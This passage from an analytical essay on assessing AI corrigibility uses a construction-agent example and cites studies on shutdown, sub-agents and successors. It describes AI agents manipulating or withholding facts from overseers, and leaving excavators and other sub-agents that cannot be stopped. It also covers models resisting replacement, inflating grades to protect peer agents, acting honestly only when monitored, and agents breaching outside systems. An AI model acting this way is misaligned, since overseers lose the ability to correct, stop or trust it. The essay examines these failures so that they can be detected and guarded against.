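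But the 2015 desideratum only requires a utility function that doesn't reward the agent for causing a press. An agent can report the mistake because its overseers need to know about it, without gaining anything from the shutdown that follows. On this reading, Thorstad's case is no reason to drop the ban. An assessor who drops it should check that another rule covers the agent that knocks down walls.

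### Manipulation, persuasion and good work

Preventing a press raises the same difficulty, since most things that make an agent less likely to be stopped are harmless or even admirable. Theorem 1 covers any action that lowers both the agent's task score and the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues point out that an honest agent can take such an action. For example, it might spend extra effort making sure that a sub-agent is corrigible, which might make its programmers less inclined to stop it.

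An agent can change the chance of a press by doing good work, which removes a reason for pressing, or by making an honest argument, which gives the overseers a reason they can check. Manipulation to prevent a press leaves the reason for pressing in place and keeps the overseers from acting on it.

| What the construction agent does | Chance of a press | Is the decision still the overseers'? |
|---|---|---|
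| Repairs a cracked beam and reports both the crack and the repair | Falls | Yes. They have less reason to press, and they know why. |
| Shows, with figures they can check, that stopping on Friday would flood the pit | Falls | Yes, unless it created the danger to keep itself running. |
| Mentions the crack only on page 140 of an appendix | Falls | No. They lack a fact that they need. |
| Books inspections for the site manager's holidays | Falls | No. The person who would press isn't there. |
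| Reports that it is building on the neighbour's land | Rises | Yes. It has told them the truth. |
| Knocks down a wall to get attention | Rises | No. They have to press to protect the site. |

The flooding example is the hardest to judge because a warning and a threat can use the same words. The agent is giving useful information if the pit would flood because of the weather. But if it would flood because the agent removed the backup pump last week, the overseers may have good reason to leave the agent running, but only because the agent created that reason.

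Vigilance, the requirement that overseers press the button whenever they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping, excludes some of this behaviour. Carey and Everitt claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by making threats, deceiving people or withholding information. This seems too strong for withholding information, because vigilance depends on what the overseers can observe, and an agent can meet the requirement by keeping them equally ignorant in every case.

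In the earlier survey example, the ground had a 30% chance of being hollow, so vigilant overseers who had not seen the survey stopped the agent every time. Suppose the chance is only 10%, and the agent never shares its surveys. Letting it build now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, compared with 1 for stopping it, so the overseers don't press the button and still count as vigilant. If the agent is also obedient, it is shutdown instructable, even on a day when its survey shows hollow ground. If the agent shared its surveys, the overseers would stop it on those days, and their expected value would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1.

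An agent that hid only the bad surveys would fail, because a missing survey would then mean hollow ground, and overseers who let the agent continue would not be vigilant. An assessor who relies on vigilance should therefore ask what the agent never reports, as well as whether its reports are accurate.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their criterion permits other kinds of manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and the criterion would allow this because the overseers still do better with the agent than without it. The agent might even manipulate them into being vigilant. For example, the construction agent could lie about a collapse on another site so that the manager reads its reports more carefully and presses the button at the right times.

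### Keeping the decision with the overseers

Corrigibility requires more than vigilance because the 2015 definition forbids any attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers, regardless of how the attempt affects the chance of a button press or how well things turn out. The overseers must decide for themselves whether to stop the agent. To do so, they need the relevant facts, including those that count against the agent, and enough time to consider them. The agent also must not make either choice unbearable for them.

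An assessor can ask whether the agent's influence would survive if the overseers knew exactly how it worked. The repair to the beam would be just as good a reason not to press the button, but booking inspections during holidays would stop working once the manager noticed the pattern. This test is only a rough guide, since flattery often works on people who know they are being flattered.

Another check is to have the agent report the same problem to two people, only one of whom can shut it down. If the person with the button gets a more positive report, the agent is probably trying to influence whether the button is pressed. Matching reports don't rule this out, because an agent that suspects a comparison can send both people the positive version, though an independent survey would expose that.

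The overseers can also rely less on the agent's honesty. The site manager should choose the inspection dates, hire the surveyor, and have a way to learn about cracks that doesn't go through the agent. These precautions work whether the agent is scheming, chasing a bonus or just silent, but they protect less against influence that gradually changes what the overseers value or can judge.

The agent can still give its opinion. If it thinks stopping on Friday would be a mistake, it should say so, explain why, and also give the best reasons for stopping. But if the manager hasn't decided yet, the agent shouldn't call every hour with a new argument until the manager gives in.

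## Checking what keeps running after the agent has stopped

The construction agent's excavators keep digging after the agent shuts down, because it wrote their software without a stop function. Soares and colleagues use the example to argue that a utility-indifferent agent may foresee such a problem, be able to prevent it with almost no effort, and still leave it in place.

### Why the agent won't pay for a stop function

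Suppose the agent can write either of two programs for the excavators. The first ignores the shutdown button. It scores 100 on the task, but −1,000 on the shutdown utility if somebody presses the button, because the excavators keep moving around a site that people believe is safe. The second stops the excavators safely when somebody presses the button. It takes slightly longer to write, so it scores 99.99 on the task, but its shutdown utility after a press is 0.

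Utility indifference then adds its correction term, which is the first row of the table minus the second.

| | Program that ignores the button | Program that obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Task score without a press | 100 | 99.99 |
| Shutdown score before correction | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction term | 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 | 99.99 − 0 = 99.99 |
| Shutdown score after correction | 100 | 99.99 |

Because the correction cancels the whole penalty, the agent expects 100 from the first program and 99.99 from the second, whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore writes the first program.

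Soares and colleagues state the general result as Theorem 6. If one action is better for the task by ε but worse by δ when the shutdown button is pressed, the agent prefers that action, however small ε is and however large δ is. This follows directly from Theorem 4, which shows that the agent values every first action at the task score it would bring without a press. That score does not depend on δ.

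The same applies to any hardware the agent acquires, any process it starts and any change it makes to its own code. Soares and colleagues expect this problem to be harder to fix than managing the news, because the compensating utility term is what makes the agent indifferent. They also see a conflict between two of their desiderata. The agent is supposed to pursue its task normally until the shutdown button is pressed, which gives it no reason to build a stop function into its sub-agents, yet it is also supposed to build only sub-agents that obey shutdown commands. Someone has to decide how much task performance the agent should give up to meet the second requirement, and under utility indifference it gives up none.

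The agent has no preference for excavators that can't be stopped, though. It would use a ready-made program with a stop function if that saved it even a minute. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, suggests arranging the market for components so that sub-agents with stop functions are always cheaper to build. That would work on this agent for as long as they stayed cheaper.

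### What causal indifference changes

A causally indifferent agent gets no refund, because it adds its scores with and without a press. The first program scores 100 − 1,000 = −900 and the second scores 99.99 + 0 = 99.99, so the agent writes the second.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces a shutdown-instructable agent under certain assumptions. One is that the agent has at least one plan that leaves everything stoppable, which is easy to satisfy here. Their weaker result about utility indifference assumes that the agent can still shut everything down after whichever first action it prefers, which it can't do in the excavator program example. Both results also assume that the agent keeps its overseers vigilant.

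The penalty for a failed shutdown must also be large enough to outweigh a small chance of failure. Suppose a third program scores 100 and has a stop function that fails one time in a million. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected loss is 0.001, so this program totals 99.999 and beats the reliable one. Carey and Everitt's proof avoids this by using a penalty greater than twice the best task score divided by the chance of failure, which for this program means a penalty above 200 million.

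With a penalty that large, the agent would abandon the entire building, worth 100, to remove a one-in-a-million chance that an excavator fails to stop. A designer probably has to accept some small chance of failure and choose the penalty accordingly, but then the proof no longer guarantees obedience with probability one.

### Sub-agents, automatic processes and lasting effects

Carey and Everitt's shutdown variable and the fourth desideratum both cover sub-agents, but the construction agent leaves other things behind as well:

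- A sub-agent pursues part of the job and adapts to circumstances. The excavator software is one if it plans a new route when a trench floods.
- An automatic process follows a fixed rule. A stock system may order ten tonnes of cement whenever the silo is three-quarters empty.
- A lasting effect needs nothing to be running. The two-year crane lease stays in force, and another firm may be building from the agent's drawings.

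The clause "every sub-agent must obey shutdown commands" covers the excavators but not the cement, because few people would call a stock system an agent. Changing it to "everything the agent started must stop" would cover the cement but not the lease, because a lease isn't a running process. The site manager needs to know that the lease exists, whether it can be cancelled and what that would cost.

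Lasting effects are especially hard to correct when they involve somebody else. The site manager can have the agent's wall knocked down without asking another company. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that one organisation cannot reverse a commitment to another on its own. It has to rely on cooperation, the contract's dispute procedure or the law, all of which work at human speed, even though the agent may have signed the lease in seconds.

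Some cases are hard to classify. Holtman imagines an agent that runs a car factory and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the factory's cars. If the public decides to end petrol-car production, the agent will probably stop the subsidy. But it is unclear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it must prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

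Holtman suggests using property rights to draw the boundary. "Stop" could then mean minimizing physical activity, such as motion, in the parts of the world that the agent owns. This would leave the hobbyists alone. On the construction site, however, the groundwater pump would turn off and the crane lease would stay in force, so this definition could not replace a list of what should stop and what should continue.

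### Holtman's car factory

Holtman set out to repair the failure behind Theorem 6 and tested the repair in a simulated factory. The agent earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for each one afterwards. It earns 1 for each electric car both before and after the press. The agent can also give up some production to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

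In one experiment, the agent can build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars, with a sub-agent in charge. It can choose a sub-agent that stops when the main agent tells it to, or one that never stops. Both cost the same. Holtman compared four versions of the main agent:

| Version of the main agent | Which sub-agent it builds | Does it lobby to delay the press? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction term | The stoppable one | Yes |
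| Full correction term | Either; it has no preference | No |
| Full correction term plus a safety penalty | The stoppable one | No |
| 90% of the correction term | The stoppable one | Yes, a little |

The uncorrected agent would lose points on petrol cars after the button press, so it builds the stoppable line and lobbies to delay the press. The full correction removes both motives together.

The safety penalty restores only the first. It subtracts 10,000 points whenever an agent devoted to the shutdown goal could no longer reach a minimum score. The penalty is part of the task reward, so the correction term doesn't offset it. In the excavator example, the score for the program that ignores the button would fall from 100 to −9,900, whether or not anybody pressed it.

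In the 90% version of the excavator example, a program that ignores the button would score −1,000 + 0.9 × 1,100 = −10 after a press, and one that obeys would score about 90. The agent now has a good reason to write the obedient program unless a press is extremely unlikely. But a press would also lower the agent's score by about 10 points, so it again has a reason to prevent one.

Holtman's formal proof covers an agent's successors, including a later version of the agent with an altered reward function. It shows that an agent with the correction term has an incentive to keep its shutdown reward intact, as long as there is some chance that the shutdown button will be pressed and the altered successor would itself be corrigible. The correction term subtracts what an agent with the original shutdown reward would have earned, and the current agent evaluates its successor by that original reward.

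Suppose the task is worth 100 and the original shutdown reward would bring in 5 after a press. Keeping that reward gives the agent 5 + 100 − 5 = 100. If altering it would produce a successor whose behavior earns −20 by the original standard, the agent gets −20 + 100 − 5 = 75. This time the agent bears the loss itself, so it leaves the reward alone.

A large enough offer can still get the agent to remove its correction term. In another simulation, a visitor offers it extra petrol cars for doing so. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006. Holtman warns against setting the penalty too high, because the agent might then divert a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites.

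The argument is weakest for sub-agents with smaller jobs. The shutdown reward counts finished cars, so it doesn't count the output of a sub-agent that builds only petrol engines. None of the four agents is designed to have an incentive to give that sub-agent a stop function. Holtman expects advanced agents to do so anyway, because an agent unsure what it will need next year will want sub-agents it can redirect. The claim that the design meets the fourth desideratum depends on this expectation.

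The site manager needs the excavators to take orders from people. Expecting the construction agent to keep control of its sub-agents seems reasonable, but it only requires the excavators to take orders from the agent. In the simulation, the main agent sends the stop signal after its button is pressed. It can do this because the button only switches it from petrol cars to electric ones. If the construction agent switches itself off before sending a stop signal, there may be nobody left whose orders the excavators recognise.

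### Two parts with a veto each

The online essay *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an agent that should build only child agents that respond to the shutdown button and don't manipulate it. The same should hold for any agents those children build. The agent has two parts, each able to veto any action. One pursues the task and plans as if something outside the model will keep the button unpressed, while the other pursues shutdown and plans as if something will press it. If they can't agree, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

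Each part is certain whether the button will be pressed, so each will agree to give the other full control if its own prediction is wrong. Anything they agree to do before the press must be at least as good as the default for both. The shutdown part will therefore veto the excavator program that scores −1,000 after a press.

The veto is stricter than causal indifference, which adds the two scores, so a high task score can make up for a low shutdown score. If the program that ignores the button were worth 1,200 on the task, its total would be 1,200 − 1,000 = 200, and a causally indifferent agent would choose it over the obedient program. Under the veto, the shutdown part rejects any outcome worse than the default, however high the task score.

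But the veto can also stop all work. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 after a press, while even the obedient excavators leave an open trench, which scores −1. The shutdown part then vetoes them, and the agent never digs. The essay acknowledges that the shutdown utility must rank some option above doing nothing, or the shutdown part will always use its veto. It is hard to say what that option would be for a builder.

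The proposal also includes nothing to keep the button working or the operators alive. A child agent could meet the requirement to respond to the button even if the button broke months ago. An assessor therefore needs a separate requirement that somebody maintains the button and that its signal still reaches the child agents.

### Agents that start copies of themselves

In Nayebi's formal model, creating a new agent is one of the actions an agent can take. A corrigible agent may start a sub-agent only if that sub-agent also shuts down on request, leaves the off switch alone and starts only sub-agents that meet the same conditions. Nayebi's theorem, which bounds the chance of a safety violation, also applies to agents that start others in this way.

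The theorem assumes that new agents inherit the original's values, because Nayebi defines starting a new agent that way. The result is useful to designers who can enforce inheritance, for example by allowing only exact copies. It gives no reason to expect that an agent free to write any program will choose one with the same values.

The theorem also limits only the original agent's failures, not those of its copies. If fifty copies each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 40%. An assessor who wants a limit for the whole team has to know how many agents are in it.

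In Nayebi's model, choosing "off" freezes the entire state, including the sub-agents. This is convenient for a proof about behaviour before shutdown, but it means the model cannot include an excavator that keeps digging afterwards.

### The sub-agent objection to POST

One objection to POST is that it concerns only how long the agent itself runs, so the agent might still create sub-agents that resist shutdown.

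Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create shutdownable sub-agents, but gives two reasons for optimism. The first is that exact copies are easy to make, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a capable agent without that neutrality, the original would probably have to train one, and would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. The second is that people could watch for the creation of such agents more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

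The second reason is that a neutral agent won't spend resources to make an early shutdown less likely. It therefore won't spend resources on creating resistant sub-agents in secret, so people will probably notice if it tries to create any.

Both replies are more convincing for a sub-agent that protects its creator than for an excavator. The excavator software isn't a copy of the construction agent, and it may be simple enough to write without any training. Leaving out the stop function also saves effort. The program without it scores 0.01 more whether the agent's life is short or long, so a neutral agent chooses that program. The agent won't accept a lower score to hide the missing function or to report it, so somebody has to inspect the software.

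Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents for POST by having them collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing certain buttons made the game longer. The agents collected nearly as many coins as they could for each length of game and showed little tendency to favour one length over another. This is encouraging evidence about an agent's attitude to its own shutdown, but the task doesn't test what kind of sub-agents it would build.

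### Stopping a team

Reid and colleagues recommend that an interrupt reach every level below a supervising agent, because unauthorised sub-agents can otherwise keep running after someone terminates the supervisor. Perez counts at least six places where someone might halt an agentic system, and notes that requests it has already sent to other programs persist after the halt. For example, if the construction agent ordered cement a second before someone pressed the stop button, the cement would still be delivered.

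Passing a stop order down also assumes that the team's structure is known. Perez recounts the July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a test, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A stop order passed from each agent to its sub-agents would not have followed the links these agents had made among themselves.

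Testing the agents one at a time can miss such problems. Suppose the construction agent shares the site with a scheduling agent, and each takes over the other's work if the other stops responding, a sensible precaution against crashes. Each agent passes its own shutdown test. But when the site manager stops the construction agent for using the wrong plans, the scheduling agent continues the work from the same plans. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system, including what happens when a sub-agent becomes unavailable or a message arrives late.

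Stopping every agent at once isn't always safe either. Perez compares agents to railways, where halting one train affects the others, so operators have to coordinate the stop across the network. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate it.

Coordination becomes harder still when the agents belong to several companies. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those governed by one organisation, those shared by several under common rules, and those on the open internet. One organisation can reach every agent in the first kind, but in the other two the site manager can stop the purchasing agent and not the supplier's agent it has been negotiating with. Each company's logs also record only its own side of the negotiation.

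### Control over everything the agent set in motion

On a building site, a corrigible agent must keep its overseers able to correct the automatic processes it starts and the lasting effects of its work, as well as its sub-agents. After the agent has shut down, the overseers should be able to find whatever it set in motion, and then stop it, change it or let it continue.

Each thing that keeps running needs its own preparation. The excavators need a stop function that responds directly to the site manager. The manager needs the password to the stock system to stop the cement orders. The crane lease needs a cancellation clause, which the agent has to negotiate before it signs.

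The agent should make these preparations as it works. If it waits until the shutdown button is pressed, it must either stop before they are done or keep running to finish them. It should also keep a list of what it has started, who can stop each item and what would happen if they did, so that an assessor can check the list independently.

Some processes can have an expiry date. A standing order for cement might lapse every Friday unless the site manager renews it, so a forgotten order wastes at most a week's cement. The groundwater pump should not have an expiry date, because forgetting to renew it could flood the pit.

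Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by having them reconstruct a finished piece of work and identify where they could have intervened. The same exercise would suit a shutdown. The assessor switches the agent off, gives the site manager its records and times how long the manager takes to find and cancel the cement order. A one-day trial may miss a payment that goes out on the first of the month, so the assessor should also ask the bank for a list of scheduled payments.

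## Checking whether correction still changes anything

Even if the site manager can now stop the construction agent, the excavators and the cement orders within a minute, they may still have no practical way to change the building. Stopping the agent may cost too much, its replacement may follow the same plans, or nobody on the site may be able to tell anymore that the plans are wrong.

### When stopping costs more than carrying on

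The construction agent is putting up the wrong building. It also runs the pumps that keep groundwater out of the foundation pit, and nobody else on the site knows how to operate them. If the overseers let it finish, the outcome for them will be −5, where 0 is neutral. If they stop it, the pit will flood, the street beside it will subside, and the outcome for them will be −20.

The agent meets two of the three parts of shutdown instructability:

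- Obedience holds, because the agent would shut down immediately if anybody pressed the button.
- Vigilance holds, because −5 is better than −20, so the overseers are right to leave the agent running.
- Caution fails, because shutting the agent down leaves the overseers at −20, well below the baseline.

Carey and Everitt added caution to their criterion to close this loophole. Non-obstruction does not require caution, so this agent would satisfy it. A test that sends shutdown requests would also miss the problem. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test would give full marks to an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown. The construction agent would also get full marks, though its overseers may know exactly what is happening.

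Dependence usually builds up gradually. Suppose letting the agent finish always causes 5 units of harm, while stopping it causes 2 units after the first week and another 2 for each week after that. Overseers who discover the wrong plans in the first two weeks will stop the agent. From the third week, stopping it causes at least 6 units, so they will leave it running. An assessor who checks caution only on the first day would approve this agent.

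The same loss of 20 can have very different causes.

| Why stopping the agent floods the pit | Where the overseers would be if they had never used it | Where they are if they stop it now |
|---|---|---|
| It removed the manual controls to make itself hard to stop | 0 | −20 |
| It ran the pumps so well that the manager let the pump crew go | 0 | −20 |
| The river rose, and no crew could have kept the pit dry | −20 | −20 |

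With a baseline of 0, the agent fails caution in all three cases. That seems unfair in the river case, where the agent is holding off a disaster it did not create. An assessor can allow for this by setting the baseline to the overseers' position without the agent.

The agent then still fails in the other two cases, rightly, because correcting it in either would do more harm than the overseers can accept. But the two cases need different remedies. An agent that removed the controls on purpose needs retraining or replacing. If the manager let the crew go, nobody was trying to make the agent indispensable, and the manager mainly needs to hire a crew.

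Suppose a standby crew lowers the overseers' payoff by 1. With the crew in place, the overseers end up at −6 if they let the agent finish and −1 if they stop it. They therefore press the button, and end up 4 better off than without the crew. The agent still misses the baseline by 1, but most overseers would probably accept that in exchange for being able to stop it.

The manager should not rely on the agent's own account of how hard it would be to replace. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check such accounts. A model sees performance figures for a deployed system and a possible replacement, and says whether the improvement justifies switching. It answers once as the deployed system and once as the replacement. If it finds the improvement too small as the deployed system but large enough as the replacement, the figures cannot explain the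 difference, because they are the same both times.

A model could pass this check and still be wrong about the pumps. Switching the agent off for a dry weekend while the crew runs the site would provide better evidence.

### Successors that inherit a fault

A replacement agent may behave the same way as the old one if the old one helped write its code, its training data or the tests it had to pass. The fourth desideratum in "Corrigibility" (2015) offers little protection against this, since it only concerns whether successors obey shutdown commands. A successor could obey every shutdown command and still repeat the behavior that overseers meant to correct by replacing the old agent.

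A fault can also pass to a successor through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's traits from text unrelated to those traits. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes the experiments in detail.

In one of them, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out every answer that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction showed no comparable shift.

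In another experiment, the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

The researchers then used the teacher's worked solutions to school maths problems, which are closer to real training data. They discarded wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of those answers recommended murder.

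A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher. If the student then learns to imitate the teacher on any data, its weights move at least slightly in the direction of the teacher's change. The result depends on the shared starting point. In the experiments, traits rarely passed between different models, and the one clear exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights.

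A manager who wants a fresh start should therefore avoid training a new agent on the old one's output, especially if both come from the same original model. Inspecting the data is not enough, because the filters in these experiments found nothing wrong with it.

The teacher models were not acting to influence other models. The researchers chose the traits, the data and the student models, and they used simpler prompts than a commercial developer would. A preference for owls is also very different from a plan for a particular building, and the researchers leave open which complex traits can pass between models and whether later training on harmless data removes them.

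Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk is smaller for developers who train all of a successor's weights. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and LoRA does not appear in their theorem, so it would be rash to rely on full training to avoid the effect.

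### Accepting shutdown because nothing will change

A model might also shape its successor because it regards the successor as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to give particular answers about what "I" refers to. Each model had separate versions that identified with its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short question-and-answer exchanges that contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements.

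The trained versions became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. For example, those that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to replace those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. When Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor, those that identified with something that can exist in several places at once, such as weights or a goal, tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves.

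Another of their experiments is more relevant to judging a shutdown criterion. In it, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute that can do it equally well. The table gives the share of decisions in favor of the proposal.

| What the model identifies with | Substitute is identical | Substitute is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | 47% | 58% |
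| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |

The trained models were willing to shut down for an identical substitute because shutdown would then change nothing they cared about. An assessor who offered only identical substitutes would conclude that the models were unusually willing to shut down in general. A shutdown test should therefore include a replacement with different aims, because that is the kind overseers need when the aims are the problem.

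Hao and Ho trained these self-conceptions into the models and tested them on choices in short written scenarios, so the results do not show that ordinary models have them. Without that training, the models identified an identical deployment as themselves less than 1% of the time.

### Models that protect other models

Overseers may use one model to decide whether another should stay in service. In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models do this job honestly. A model learned from company files or its own stored memory how well it had worked with another AI agent. It then either graded that agent, knowing that a poor grade meant shutdown, or managed a server holding the agent's weights. The researchers counted how often the model inflated grades, changed the shutdown settings, moved the weights to safety, or behaved honestly only when monitored.

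*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five models, found the same general pattern as the original: models protected other agents, and did so more when the two had worked well together. The replication is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and the write-up gives the number of runs per condition as 50 in one place and 100 in another.

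The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, the rates of inflated grading did not differ significantly between the two versions. This counts against the idea that AI systems are especially loyal to one another. They may be reluctant to get any colleague dismissed, but the researchers did not study the cause. Overseers face the same problem either way, because an inflated grade keeps a faulty agent at work.

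Training may also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it much. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate was 16.3% after the first stage of training and 15.1% at the end. Moving weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. An assessor who checked only for moved weights would have reported a large improvement.

None of these experiments involved a successor, so they do not show whether the construction agent would grade its own replacement leniently. They are still a good reason for the manager to have somebody else grade the replacement. If the grader has to be a model, the manager can include some work with known faults and check whether the grade depends on whose name is on the work.

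### Overseers who can no longer judge

Carey and Everitt's criterion permits manipulation that the agent's good work outweighs, which can include manipulation of the overseers' moods and preferences. Suppose the construction agent does work worth 12, but also pressures the manager into a larger budget that the manager will regret, a harm of 4. Letting the agent continue is worth 8 and stopping it is worth 0, so a vigilant manager leaves it running. The manager would prefer the work without the pressure, but with only a shutdown button, they must accept both or neither. Under Soares and colleagues' definition, a corrigible agent also lets people alter it, so the manager could remove the pressure and keep the work.

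Changes in preferences are harder to deal with. Suppose the client wants a park, and an office block would be worth −8 to them. The agent spends a year showing them flattering pictures of office blocks, until they value one at 6 and let the agent build it. The client is vigilant by their new preferences, but by their old ones they have missed a necessary press and the agent has failed the criterion. The assessor must decide which preferences to use, and neither choice is always right, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Recording what the client wants, and why, before the agent starts work would help, as would having someone who has not dealt with the agent review any large change in those preferences.

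Overseers can also lose their skill at noticing faults. Suppose one beam in ten is cracked. Building on a sound beam is worth 2, building on a cracked one is worth −28, and stopping is worth 0. An inspector who catches nine cracked beams in ten and never rejects a sound one gives the overseers an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.01 × 28 = 1.52 per beam.

After two years of letting the agent check the beams, the inspector catches only half of the cracked ones. The expected value falls to 0.9 × 2 − 0.05 × 28 = 0.40. The overseers still do better by continuing whenever the inspector approves a beam, so they count as vigilant and the agent meets the whole criterion. If the inspector caught only three in ten, continuing after an approval would have a negative expected value. Vigilant overseers would then have to stop the agent whatever the inspector said, so inspecting would be pointless.

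This calculation treats the inspector's verdict as what the overseers observe. If the assessor instead counts the crack itself as observed, because the inspector looked straight at it, even the skilled inspector fails, since vigilance has to hold with probability one. An assessor should say which reading they use and measure the inspector's skill directly by including a few beams with known cracks.

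The agent may never have intended any of this. Taking over a tedious job is usually a favour. The 2015 ban on attempting to manipulate the programmers does not cover it, but the duty to preserve their ability to correct the agent does. A corrigible agent would therefore leave some beams for the inspector to check unaided, and would warn the manager if the inspector started missing cracks.

### An agent that thinks it already knows

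Some researchers have hoped that an agent would welcome correction if it wanted what people want but was unsure what that was. In a model called the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell show that such an agent has a reason to keep its off switch working, because a person who presses it gives the agent information about what people want.

Suppose the construction agent is 60% sure that the client wants a garage. A garage is worth 10 if they do and −10 if they don't. Building it without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent asks first and the client always answers correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it asks. If the agent is 99% sure, asking is worth 9.9 and building without asking is worth 9.8, and if it is certain, asking gains nothing.

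In the problem of fully updated deference, an agent has learned everything it expects to learn from people, so it has no further reason to listen to them.

If people make mistakes, the problem appears well before the agent is certain. If the client answers correctly 95% of the time, asking helps the agent only while it is less than 95% sure. An agent that was 99% sure and heard "stop" would conclude that the client had probably made a mistake, and would still be about 84% sure that they wanted the garage.

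*The Veto Variable* (2026) says the result also depends on the agent being unable to get the same information elsewhere. If it can, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that even an agent that shares its overseers' aims may resist shutdown when it knows something they don't.

An agent's confidence would do little harm if it were right about what people want. Carey and Everitt define a property called shutdown alignment, meaning that an agent shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for its overseers, whether or not they ask. They prove that an agent that knows exactly what people want has this property under certain conditions. They also prove that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent will follow a vigilant overseer's requests, but one condition is that the agent is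 uncertain about what people want. Without that uncertainty, it might shut down at the right times and still ignore its instructions.

The danger comes from an agent that is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent score the −50 as 54. An agent with this error takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the people lose on average whatever instructions they give.

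Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. If designers instead force the agent to stop on command, people can order the safe action and then a shutdown. Their payoff is 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, for an expected payoff of 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the situations in which the command works, the expected payoff becomes negative again.

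Defenders of the approach reply that any design fails if someone builds it wrongly, and that designers can make the agent uncertain about a wider range of possibilities. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't answer Carey's main objection. A shutdown button is meant for cases where the other safeguards have failed, and an agent cannot reason about every possible error in its own design. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve people's interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

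Other replies do not rely on the agent's uncertainty. Nayebi makes waiting for human approval the agent's highest-ranked goal, so the agent waits however sure it is. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that training an agent to defer might produce a stable tendency to stay corrigible. Either might work if the training succeeds, but Christiano's suggestion is harder to assess because it is a prediction about how training will turn out.

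An obedient agent can have this problem too. Suppose the manager stops the construction agent, tells it that the client wants a park, and restarts it. The agent is 99% sure the client wants a garage, so it treats the message as a probable mistake and goes back to laying the garage floor. It stops whenever the manager asks, but resumes work on the garage after every restart.

Such an agent may also see no harm in distorting its instructions. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator wants one of three things, and the agent can manipulate the operator into asking for the wrong one. The agent thinks it knows how the request has shifted, so it corrects for this and expects to deliver what the operator wanted. If it is wrong about the shift, the operator's expected utility is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. An agent that left the operator alone and did as they asked would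 achieve 2/3, whichever way manipulation would have shifted the request.

### Correction that is informed, affordable and effective

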